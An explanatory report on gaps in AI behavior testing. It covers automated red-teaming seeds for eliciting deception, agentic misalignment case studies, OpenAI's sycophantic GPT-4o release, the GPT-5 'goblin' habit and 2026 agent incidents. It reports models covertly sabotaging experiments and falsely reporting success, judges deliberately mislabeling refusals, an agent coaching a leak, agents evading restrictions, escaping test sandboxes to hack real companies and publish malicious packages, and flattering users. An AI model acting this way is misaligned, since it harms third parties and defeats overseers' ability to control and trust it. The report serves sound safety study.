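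In the first pilot experiment, AlphaPetri evolved 15 seeds over three generations to elicit deception from Kimi K2 Instruct. Four succeeded, meaning the judge scored the target's deception at 7 or more out of 10. For comparison, five of 15 human-written seeds sampled from Petri's original 111 succeeded, a result the authors call parity.

The result is compatible with equal success rates, but also with a large difference in either direction. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 11% to 52% for the evolved seeds and from about 15% to 58% for the human ones. The interval for the difference runs from the evolved seeds doing 36 percentage points worse to doing 24 points better. If human seeds really worked 50% of the time and evolved seeds 25%, the evolved seeds would still match them, beat them or fall only one success short in about one in five comparisons with 15 seeds per group.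 A study would need roughly 360 seeds in each group to show that two success rates of around 30% are within ten percentage points of each other.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The evolved seeds came from a single run and may share ancestors, so they give less information than 15 independent seeds would. The search also optimized them for deception, whereas Petri's original collection covers many other behaviors. MiniMax M2 was both a seed generator and the judge, so the search may have favored seeds that score well with that particular judge.

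The pilot does show that open models can write working seeds on a small budget. A Claude Sonnet model was less useful as a generator because it often refused to write adversarial seeds. A second experiment tested 43 seeds on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had been evolved against other models. One elicited deception, and several elicited other misbehavior.

### Searching for scenarios and choosing behaviors

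AlphaPetri automates the search for scenarios, but within a list of behaviors that people wrote. The search can change the seed $s$ freely but not the set of dimensions $d$, because $T(s)$ contains only dimensions that Petri already has. The system's list of "undiscovered" behaviors likewise consists of Petri dimensions that no seed has triggered yet, so it omits any behavior missing from Petri's list.

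Suppose again that a model quietly favors one brand of running shoe, and that Petri has no dimension for commercial bias. AlphaPetri might produce 10,000 seeds, and some of the conversations might mention shoes. But the judge would have nowhere to record the preference, so those seeds would get no credit for revealing it and the search wouldn't favor similar ones. The novelty bonus doesn't solve this, because the pilot measured novelty by how much the seeds differed in meaning. A seed about a hospital and one about a shipping company can differ greatly and still elicit the same lie.

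When a harmful behavior isn't on the list, the judge can record it under a heading that is. In the paper's second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave detailed help with a simulated attack on a financial company's login system. The judge scored the transcript 6 out of 10 for facilitating terrorism, though the paper points out that the scenario was about financial cybercrime. If the search counts this as a hit, terrorism will look less rare and financial crime will still be missing from the results. A person then has to read the transcript to see that the list needs another entry.

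The two tasks overlap somewhat. An unusual seed might lead a target into behavior that nobody had listed, and the judge might flag it as "concerning". But "concerning" is probably one of the easiest dimensions to trigger, so its rarity bonus would be small, and the search couldn't tell a new kind of failure from a familiar one. AlphaPetri aims to discover new families of behavior but leaves it to people to confirm that a discovery is new. A model could also write new dimensions, since each is a text description. AlphaPetri doesn't attempt this, so its pilot provides little evidence of how well models would do it.

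### How researchers chose the July 2026 scenarios

In July 2026, Anthropic and its collaborators used Petri for a set of case studies on harmful behavior by AI agents, reported in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). To choose the scenarios, the researchers thought of situations in which an agent's failure would plausibly cause harm, wrote them up as simulated deployments, ran them in Petri and read the transcripts themselves. One scenario drew on a real incident in which an AI agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

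The published cases are the most striking ones from this search, and the researchers often adjusted a scenario to suit particular models. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro objects to an experiment on another model, secretly disables the experiment and reports success. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, compared with one of 20 for Kimi K2.6 and none for the other ten models. But Gemini was one of the models the researchers used to develop the scenario, so a different version might have led another model to do the same. The researchers add that 20 runs can show that a behavior recurs in a model but are too few to rank models, which is another reason not to conclude much from AlphaPetri's 15 against 15.

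The researchers found one of the four failures, motivated mislabeling, by chance while reviewing audit transcripts. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge sometimes gave wrong labels to Claude models that had refused to run experiments harming fictional AI subjects. Petri's dimensions describe the target's behavior, so they could not have revealed this fault in the judge.

Lynch and colleagues then tested it with 18 transcripts in which the target had refused an instruction. When the prompt warned that the correct label, "non-compliant", would be used to train away such refusals, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls. The rate fell to 3.3% when the prompt attached this consequence to the wrong label instead. The effect was much weaker in other companies' models, but all the transcripts showed Claude refusing for reasons that Claude judges may share. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as Petri's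 auditor, also gave the wrong label in all ten runs when it was asked to label the target at the end of an audit and given the same warning.

Another case went beyond what the researchers had written into the scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 played an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic and discovered that the company was about to overstate a safety result. Under the seed's instructions, the auditor could not suggest leaking the information. After the company dismissed the model's concerns and blocked its email to outside auditors, the model gave the evidence to a frightened junior employee and helped her word a question about it, which she posted in a chat channel that safety researchers at other organizations could read. The researchers have no reliable automated judge for this kind of coaching, because each step can look reasonable by itself. Their frequency chart for the scenario counts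 only leaks by the model itself, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero out of 20 in the version of the scenario used for the chart.

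## The GPT-4o sycophancy release: a known risk that was not on the test list

In April 2025, some months before Anthropic released Petri and Bloom, OpenAI shipped a version of ChatGPT that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to side with the user even when the user is wrong or about to do something harmful. OpenAI's staff had discussed this risk, and the company's published rules discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-release tests tracked it.

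### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first, short account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On May 2, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which acknowledges that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them toward impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. For example, if a user wrote that he was about to quit his job in a rage, the model might congratulate him without asking about his savings.

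By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

It is hard to tell how much harm the update did in those few days. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, reports nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. That count is not specific to the April update, and the March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, by the investigation's reporters, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), dates one of the first signs of trouble to March, when OpenAI's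 leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who were having incredible conversations with the chatbot.

OpenAI traces the problem mainly to training. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce responses that score well on a mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it follows the company's rules and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The system message may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

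### What each layer of review could detect

OpenAI reviewed the update in several ways. In offline evaluations, it ran the update on prepared datasets covering math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results looked good, including most of those on behavior, but OpenAI later judged the datasets too narrow and too shallow to catch sycophancy.

Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. They also covered answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. With sycophancy, the user means no harm and the damage comes from the chatbot's agreement, so a model can refuse every request for malware and still encourage a manic user to sell his house. OpenAI had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release.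 Red-teaming might have turned up something unexpected, but OpenAI did it only for frontier models and risky new products. This update may not have qualified, because OpenAI expected it to be fairly subtle.

In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. This was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI tested the update with the same kind of thumbs-up rating it had used to train it. Enrolling more users would have given a more precise estimate of how much people liked the new version, but it wouldn't have addressed the problem that people can like a chatbot that is bad for them.

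OpenAI's experts also talked to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". They relied on experience, taste and their knowledge of the company's rules rather than a fixed scoring list. Some reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

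According to The Decoder's summary of the New York Times investigation, the testers were much more definite. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone called the candidate version, labeled "HH" internally, too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Management approved it anyway because users in the A/B test had come back more often. This may be compatible with OpenAI's account. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article on the incident, takes OpenAI's statement to mean that testers had no explicit instructions about sycophancy, in which case they could still have noticed it. If OpenAI instead meant that no tester mentioned sycophancy, one of the accounts is wrong.

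### A failure of prioritizing

On either account, sycophancy was a known risk before April 2025. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance and mirroring, but had not made them part of its release process. It failed to prioritize the risk again just before launch, when it weighed good test results and happy users against the testers' misgivings and decided to release.

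The sycophancy was evidently common, since the testers sensed something in a limited number of conversations and the public noticed within days. But the automated tests had almost no way of catching it (the $r$ used earlier was close to zero), and more tests of the behaviors already on the list, such as ten times as many math problems, would not have changed that.

A small test for sycophancy could have been enough to detect the problem. Suppose, using invented figures, that the old version flattered the user inappropriately in 10% of test conversations and the new one in 40%. Testing each version on 50 conversations would then show a statistically significant difference about 95% of the time.

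The incident can be read as an argument for human judgment. The programmer Simon Willison thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary that shares its title with OpenAI's post). His view has considerable merit, because before launch only the people who talked to the model without a fixed list of things to score noticed the problem.

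But people also drew up the list of tests without sycophancy on it and decided to launch. The testers recognized the behavior, or at least sensed it, but the organization responded badly to their reports. The lack of a test probably made this worse, because the testers had only an impression to set against favorable numbers. A measured rise in sycophancy would have been harder to dismiss.

Even so, a test might not have settled whether to delay the release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agrees in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that OpenAI should have tested for sycophancy, but asks what the tests would have shown. If the version already in use was also sycophantic, as the newspaper's account suggests, a test would have shown that the new version was worse, and someone would still have had to decide whether the difference justified a delay.

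### Generating tests from published rules

A model choosing what to test might well have included sycophancy. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, and OpenAI had issued a new version on April 11, two weeks before the release. Under its sycophancy rule, which *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reprints in full, the assistant should not flatter users or change its position just to agree with them. The rule comes with examples of good and bad replies, including one where a user asks for an opinion on a definition of the electoral college. The bad reply calls the definition great and suggests no changes, while the good one calls it accurate but short and suggests what to add. A model asked to write a test for every rule would need no special insight to cover this one, because the example is nearly a test already.

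OpenAI had started doing this. In February 2025, ten weeks before the release, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a set of prompts for testing how well models follow each principle in the Model Spec. Models had helped generate the prompts, and experts had reviewed them. If the set covered each principle, OpenAI already had some prompts about sycophancy when it released the update. Yet OpenAI later said that no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy. This supports the view that a model can propose such a test, and suggests that the missing evaluation wasn't due to a lack of proposals.

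SpecEval shows that outsiders can do the same thing with little human labor. Ahmed and colleagues took 118 statements from three sets of rules: OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution for Claude and the rules for Sparrow, an earlier Google chatbot. GPT-4.1 proposed scenarios for each statement and turned them into prompts. It then answered the prompts and rated its own answers from 1 to 5. The ratings guided the next round of scenarios. After three rounds, the researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, or 2,360 in all. People checked only a small random sample of them.

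The researchers then gave the prompts to 16 models from six developers, and judge models marked whether each response complied with its statement. When each developer's own model served as both target and judge, Anthropic's complied with its developer's rules 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Generating the text cost about $60 and judging it about $25. "Avoid sycophancy" was one of the 46 OpenAI statements, and like the others it got 20 prompts. But the versions of GPT-4o in the study dated from 2024, so the results cannot show whether these prompts would have caught the April update.

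The judging was less reliable than the listing. Under OpenAI's rule on imminent harm, the assistant should give only generic advice and admit its lack of expertise. In one prompt, a user said a friend was unconscious beside a pool and no one there knew CPR. Three leading models gave CPR instructions, and all the judges marked the responses as breaking the rule. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the judges followed the narrow wording of the rule and missed its purpose. A flawed rule can thus produce a flawed test, and in this case a person had to read the judges' explanations to discover the problem.

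People didn't agree much about compliance either. Three annotators labeled 60 responses to prompts based on OpenAI's rules, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of responses on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The three pairs of annotators scored 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02. Part of the reason is that most responses complied, which pushes kappa down. If two raters each mark 90% of responses as compliant, they will agree on 82% by chance, so actual agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. The judge models agreed with each annotator at least as well, on average, as the other annotators did, but that was a low bar.

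Some rules are also harder than others to turn into tests. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes LEST, a framework that matches developers' safety claims with existing benchmark prompts. It then alters the prompts in seven controlled ways to see whether the model's behavior changes, but only for claims where a refusal is a suitable sign of correct behavior. A claim about sycophancy would probably not qualify, because the right response to a weak poem is honest criticism rather than a refusal.

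A rule-based generator also depends on what people have already written into the rules. The April rules covered flattery, but OpenAI added guidance on delusional and manic users only in October 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025). A capable model might have included such users anyway when it wrote scenarios about sycophancy. It's much less likely that any rulebook would have led it to test for the goblin habit.

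### What OpenAI changed

In its May account, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to letting behavior problems block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. Under that policy, the testers' misgivings could have stopped the April update. OpenAI also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

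The tests based on the Model Spec have grown since then. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents 596 prompts that cover 225 clauses of the document. Models such as GPT-5 helped write the prompts, each with a short scoring guide, and at least one researcher reviewed every prompt. GPT-5 Thinking grades each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the response passes if the median grade is 6 or 7. Of the six models reported, GPT-4o had the lowest pass rate, at 72%, and GPT-5 Thinking had the highest, at 89%. OpenAI changed the rules after it trained the older models, which may explain part of the gap.

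This suite averages fewer than three prompts per clause, so its overall score can hide a single bad behavior, as Petri's averages over all its seeds can. If a new model version went from passing three flattery prompts to failing all three, its score would fall by only half a percentage point. Guo and Wolfe warn that the overall scores give no extra weight to important behaviors or common situations, and they recommend comparing models section by section. They also describe the suite as a low-resolution view of the whole document and point to OpenAI's other evaluations for detail on particular problems.

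People outside the company can find it hard to check which rules have tests. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* gives the example of the system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model. The card discusses how the model avoids destroying data, but doesn't clearly evaluate whether it pauses to ask for approval when it should, which the Model Spec also covers.

The commercial pressure behind the April decision also continued. The Decoder reports that OpenAI gave ChatGPT a warmer tone again in October 2025 because users missed GPT-4o's friendliness. That month, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the company aimed to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

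## The goblin habit in GPT-5 models: a failure nobody had named

In November 2025, seven months after the sycophancy release, OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, and ChatGPT began to mention goblins more often. It used them mostly as metaphors. For example, it might tell a programmer who asked about a bug that a little goblin was living in his code. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before it caused trouble, but nobody had listed the goblin habit as a possible failure, and the company did not explain it until the following spring.

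### From GPT-5.1 to a ban on creatures

The main account of the case is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026). A fault in a new model often shows up as a falling evaluation score or a jump in a training metric, which helps engineers find the change responsible, but this one did not. Users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen it use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the check. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%.

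The habit may be older than that. Ace Linguist (2026), a language blogger who looked through old chats, thinks the creatures arrived with GPT-4o, and OpenAI also allows for an earlier start. OpenAI's account gives only relative increases, so a 175% rise could mean going from one answer in a million to almost three in a million, or from one in a thousand to almost three in a thousand. OpenAI didn't find the level especially alarming at the time.

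With GPT-5.4, which was in use by March 2026, both users and employees noticed a much bigger increase. A second internal analysis found that the goblins clustered in conversations where the user had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Per response, that is about 78 times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT:

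$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78.$$

Under the Nerdy personality, mentions of goblins rose by 3,881%, or roughly fortyfold, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, according to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Became So Obsessed With Goblins That OpenAI Had to Intervene* quotes a Wall Street Journal report about Barron Roth, a product manager who counted more than 20 unprompted mentions. In one, the chatbot called a flaw in his code a "classic little goblin".

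OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions fell, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. That model never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the company added an instruction to suppress the habit. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the instruction, which is never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reported that anyone could read it in a file OpenAI had posted with Codex's code.

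### How a reward for one style spread

When a user chose the Nerdy personality, the model received a system prompt with instructions to be a playful, nerdy mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its models to follow this prompt, with a reward signal meant to encourage the personality.

Suppose the model writes two equally good explanations of why a program keeps running out of memory, and one of them adds that a goblin is hoarding it. If the reward signal gives that answer a slightly higher score for sounding playful, training makes the whole answer more likely, including the goblin. The next batch of answers contains more goblins to reward. OpenAI found the bias by comparing answers to the same problems with and without the creature words. The Nerdy reward scored the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in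 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. This figure measures the bias's consistency, not its size.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But the same network produces all of a model's answers, so something it learns under one prompt can change its behavior under others. OpenAI tracked the creature words during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. The words could still have been much more common with the prompt, for example if their rate rose from 1% to 10% with it and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it.

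Training on earlier models' answers probably spread the habit further. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers, some of which were written by earlier models. If those examples mention goblins, the new model learns to mention them too, and its answers may become examples for the next model. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The data also mentioned frogs, but mostly for legitimate reasons.

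This explanation fits the evidence well, though OpenAI's account doesn't describe retraining a model without the Nerdy reward to check whether the goblin habit still appeared. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested part of the mechanism on two small open models. They trained the models under one fixed system prompt to imitate answers that all mentioned a goblin, then counted goblin mentions under other prompts.

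| Training on goblin answers | Goblin rate under the training prompt | Goblin rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Under a persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Under "You are a helpful assistant" | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| With no system prompt, then under a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The first row fits poorly with OpenAI's explanation, because training under a persona hardly spread the habit. One of the personas Zhao and colleagues used was even the opening line of the Nerdy prompt, and with it the gap between the training prompt and the others was about 62 percentage points.

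The last row suggests how the two results could fit together. The first stage of training used no system prompt, and afterward the goblin rate under the other prompts was 46.4%. The second stage used only a persona prompt, yet it raised that rate to 68.0%. So once a model has picked up the habit in its ordinary voice, more persona training can strengthen it under other prompts too. OpenAI's models could have picked up the habit in their ordinary voice from reused answers. The experiments used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and far smaller models, so they show only that this route is possible.

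### The hunch and the search for the cause

Someone added "goblin" and "gremlin" to the list in November on a hunch. Later, when OpenAI wanted to know why the words were becoming more common, it used its coding agent, Codex, to help compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained either word with answers to the same tasks that did not. The Nerdy reward stood out immediately. By then, people had already narrowed the question a great deal by choosing the words, noticing that they clustered in Nerdy conversations, and suspecting the personality training.

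The hunch probably made only a limited difference, though. The researcher proposed the right thing to count, OpenAI counted it, and the result didn't seem urgent. That was a reasonable decision about a harmless word, but it meant that proposing the check did not determine how much priority it got. By GPT-5.4, users and employees were noticing the goblins without any count, so OpenAI would probably have investigated even if the researcher had never spoken up. The November check mainly provided an early measurement to compare with later ones.

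The delay mattered because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI knew what caused the habit. If the company had traced it in November, it might have removed the reward signal and the creature-filled examples in time. But the pattern may have been too faint to trace then.

Even someone who knows which word to look for can write a test that misses the habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post from just before OpenAI's explanation, describes about an hour of attempts to get GPT models to say "goblin". Asked ten times for a creature starting with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Asked ten times what it would like to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure, it never mentioned goblins. Asked for its favorite word starting with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" in eight of ten tries, but GPT-5.5 never did.

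The poster took these results as evidence against the theory that the habit came from training on human feedback, but later added a link to OpenAI's account and noted that a rival guess about rewards looked right. The prompts were sensible, but most asked directly about creatures or words, while users had reported goblins appearing as metaphors in conversations about something else.

### Counting every word instead

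OpenAI could have found the increase without a hunch by counting every word in the answers of two model versions and listing those that had become more common. If a word appears $k_1$ times in a sample from the old version and $k_2$ times in an equally large sample from the new one, a simple test for rare words is

$$z=\frac{k_2-k_1}{\sqrt{k_1+k_2}}.$$

A larger $z$ means that chance is a less likely explanation for the increase. The comparison covers so many words that some will rise by chance, so the threshold has to be high. For 50,000 words, a threshold of about 4.9 keeps the chance of even one false alarm near 5%.

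Suppose "goblin" and "gremlin" each appeared 40 times in a million answers from the old version. This rate is invented, but the increases are the ones OpenAI found.

| Answers per version | "Goblin", up 175% | $z$ | "Gremlin", up 52% | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 to 11 | 1.8 | 4 to 6 | 0.6 |
| 1 million | 40 to 110 | 5.7 | 40 to 61 | 2.1 |
| 10 million | 400 to 1,100 | 18.1 | 400 to 608 | 6.6 |

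The comparison would flag "goblin" but not "gremlin" with a million answers per version, and would flag both with ten million. A company with hundreds of millions of weekly users has enough answers for this, but a test suite of a few thousand prompts would be far too small at these rates.

Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, plotted how often successive GPT models used "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words in its traffic, and confirmed that their use had risen. But it made the plot after people on social media had started talking about goblins, so it already knew which words to count.

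A comparison of all words would also produce a long list. Many words become more common between a summer and a winter sample because people ask about different things. Giving both versions the same prompts removes that problem, but new models also differ in ordinary style. Someone, or a model asked to compare the two versions, would have to pick "goblin" out of the list and decide that it mattered. OpenAI's staff saw the figure for "goblin" in November and decided that it could wait, so they might well have responded the same way to an automatic flag.

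A judge model can look for tics without a word list. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), GPT-4o read batches of answers from newly trained models and looked for unnatural text and repeated patterns. It reported that nearly all of one small model's answers opened with "Unfortunately", without being told to look for that word. That pattern was far easier to spot than the goblins would have been. At the invented rate of 110 mentions per million answers, a batch of 100 answers would mention a goblin only about 1% of the time, and a single mention wouldn't be enough to show a habit.

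The judge's instructions also matter. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes an automated audit at OpenAI that looked for new kinds of misalignment in ChatGPT conversations. The sample was about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations from March 12 to 26, a period that includes the last days of the Nerdy personality. The audit found no new type of misbehavior, and none of the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked was a verbal tic. The audit didn't necessarily fail, because a goblin metaphor is hardly misalignment.

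### What a harmless habit says about harmful ones

The goblins annoyed some users and delighted others. The harm was small, but the cause is more worrying. In Northeastern University's *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026), the researcher Christoph Riedl treats the case as a sign of a systemic problem with how companies reward their models. A reward that slightly favors confident answers could, in principle, spread false confidence in the same way the Nerdy reward spread the goblin habit.

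The small-model experiments give some support to this concern. Zhao and colleagues also trained models to praise users' solutions to math problems, and to write code that passes the visible tests without solving the task. After training only under a persona prompt, the models approved wrong solutions 46.1% of the time under other prompts, and cheated on the coding tasks 27.0% of the time. The corresponding figure for goblins was 0.4%. Some of the difference may not be due to spreading, since a model can approve wrong answers or write code that fails hidden tests before any such training. Still, the results give no reason to think only harmless quirks spread.

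We can learn much less from this case about how long a dangerous behavior would go unnoticed. OpenAI already tests for deception and harmful advice, and a 175% rise in either would presumably have worried its staff more than the rise in mentions of goblins did. The months between the first count of a funny word and the fix are therefore poor evidence of how the company would treat a serious warning.

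Goblins were unusually easy to detect once someone looked. Users could see them, employees joked about them, and a word search could count them. A coding agent that falsely reports having run its tests is harder to detect, because an honest agent also writes "All tests pass." Reading or searching the text isn't enough to distinguish the two without checking what the agent did.

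## Agent failures of 2026 that test designers had not assumed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that AI agents had misbehaved in ways that their tests for harmful behavior had missed. An agent carries out a task by taking actions, such as running programs or visiting websites, and some agents now work for days without a person stepping in. OpenAI had designed its tests assuming that tasks would be fairly short, and Anthropic had designed its cybersecurity tests assuming that everything the model could reach was simulated.

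### Tests made for shorter tasks

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes an internal model that can work on one problem for very long periods. OpenAI had announced two months earlier that this model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored internal use, the model did things that the pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

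In one case, the model had instructions to post the results of an experiment only to the company's internal chat. It instead followed the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on, which called for posting results on a public website, and spent an hour getting past the restrictions meant to keep it off the site. Earlier models had given up at this point, so they had behaved well partly because they were less persistent. In another case, the model tried to get solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and kept trying after a security check blocked its first attempt. It told the user what it was doing.

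Many safety controls check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and requiring the user's approval for sensitive ones. OpenAI found that this approach fails on long tasks, where each step can look acceptable even though the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve.

Even a large number of short tests can miss such failures. In a hypothetical case where a model has a 0.1% chance of starting something unauthorized at each action, a 20-action test will reveal this about 2% of the time, and a 2,000-action task about 86% of the time. If the chance stays constant, a hundred short tests are as likely to reveal the failure as one long task, because they also add up to 2,000 actions. But OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs. If a model starts ignoring a restriction only after 500 actions, no number of 20-action tests will reveal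 it.

### The pause and the new evaluations

OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to write adversarial evaluations. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session until the user reviews it. OpenAI reports that improvements on the new evaluations led to safer behavior in actual use, which suggests that the evaluations measured behavior that matters outside testing.

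OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop if it hadn't timed out. OpenAI gives no counts, and a replayed model doesn't always repeat its misbehavior, so the size of the improvement is unclear. OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

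OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and that testing has to be combined with close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. This is surely right, but it doesn't explain why the suite missed these particular failures. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks they should have surprised nobody. He considers a system that pursues its task against its instructions the most classic alignment failure of all. If he is right, people had raised the possibility of this behavior long before, and OpenAI lacked a test long enough to show it.

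### Skill tests that assumed a sealed simulation

The day after publishing this account, OpenAI disclosed a much more serious incident. During cybersecurity evaluations, several of its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company then began reviewing its own cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, stopped all of them that day, and had found three incidents by July 24.

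The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic uses them to learn how skilled a model is at attacking computers, which helps it decide what safeguards the model needs before release. It runs the tests without those safeguards because they would hide the model's skill. The threat Anthropic had in mind was that somebody might later use the model for an attack. The exercise itself seemed low-risk because everything in it was supposed to be fictional. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that built the environments, the models had internet access even though Anthropic told them they did not.

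In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as the fictional one, and took user data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public software repository. The repository removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages. An unreleased research model broke into one outside organization's system and stopped when it recognized a real company. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's machine.

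A capture-the-flag test is designed to measure whether the model can get the flag, so its score doesn't show whether the model harmed someone outside the test along the way. More runs would not have helped anyone notice such harm, and they would have made another break-in more likely.

This can also happen when testers give an agent internet access on purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute did so in a test of Mythos 5, and the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). However, METR (2026), an independent evaluation organization, found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in an initial scan of its own evaluations.

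### Who first asked whether the systems were real

The question of whether the models were on the real internet came up in their own output before any person raised it. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if this were the real internet. It then rejected that possibility, partly because it took the systems' 2026 date as a sign of staging. The research model reasoned about the question for about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. Opus 4.7 noted that it had reached a real website, but assumed that the site was part of the exercise. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to quit eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the run going.

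Nobody was reading the transcripts while these evaluations ran. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had expanded its monitoring of internal agents but had not covered evaluations, especially those in other firms' environments. For most evaluations, it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

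In September, Anthropic published a longer investigation, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. One experiment tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that it was on the real internet. The researchers showed each piece of evidence from the run, by itself, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. For the period when the research model was deliberating, the figures were 66% and 31%. So a model can recognize a problem in a transcript that another copy explained away while working on the task.

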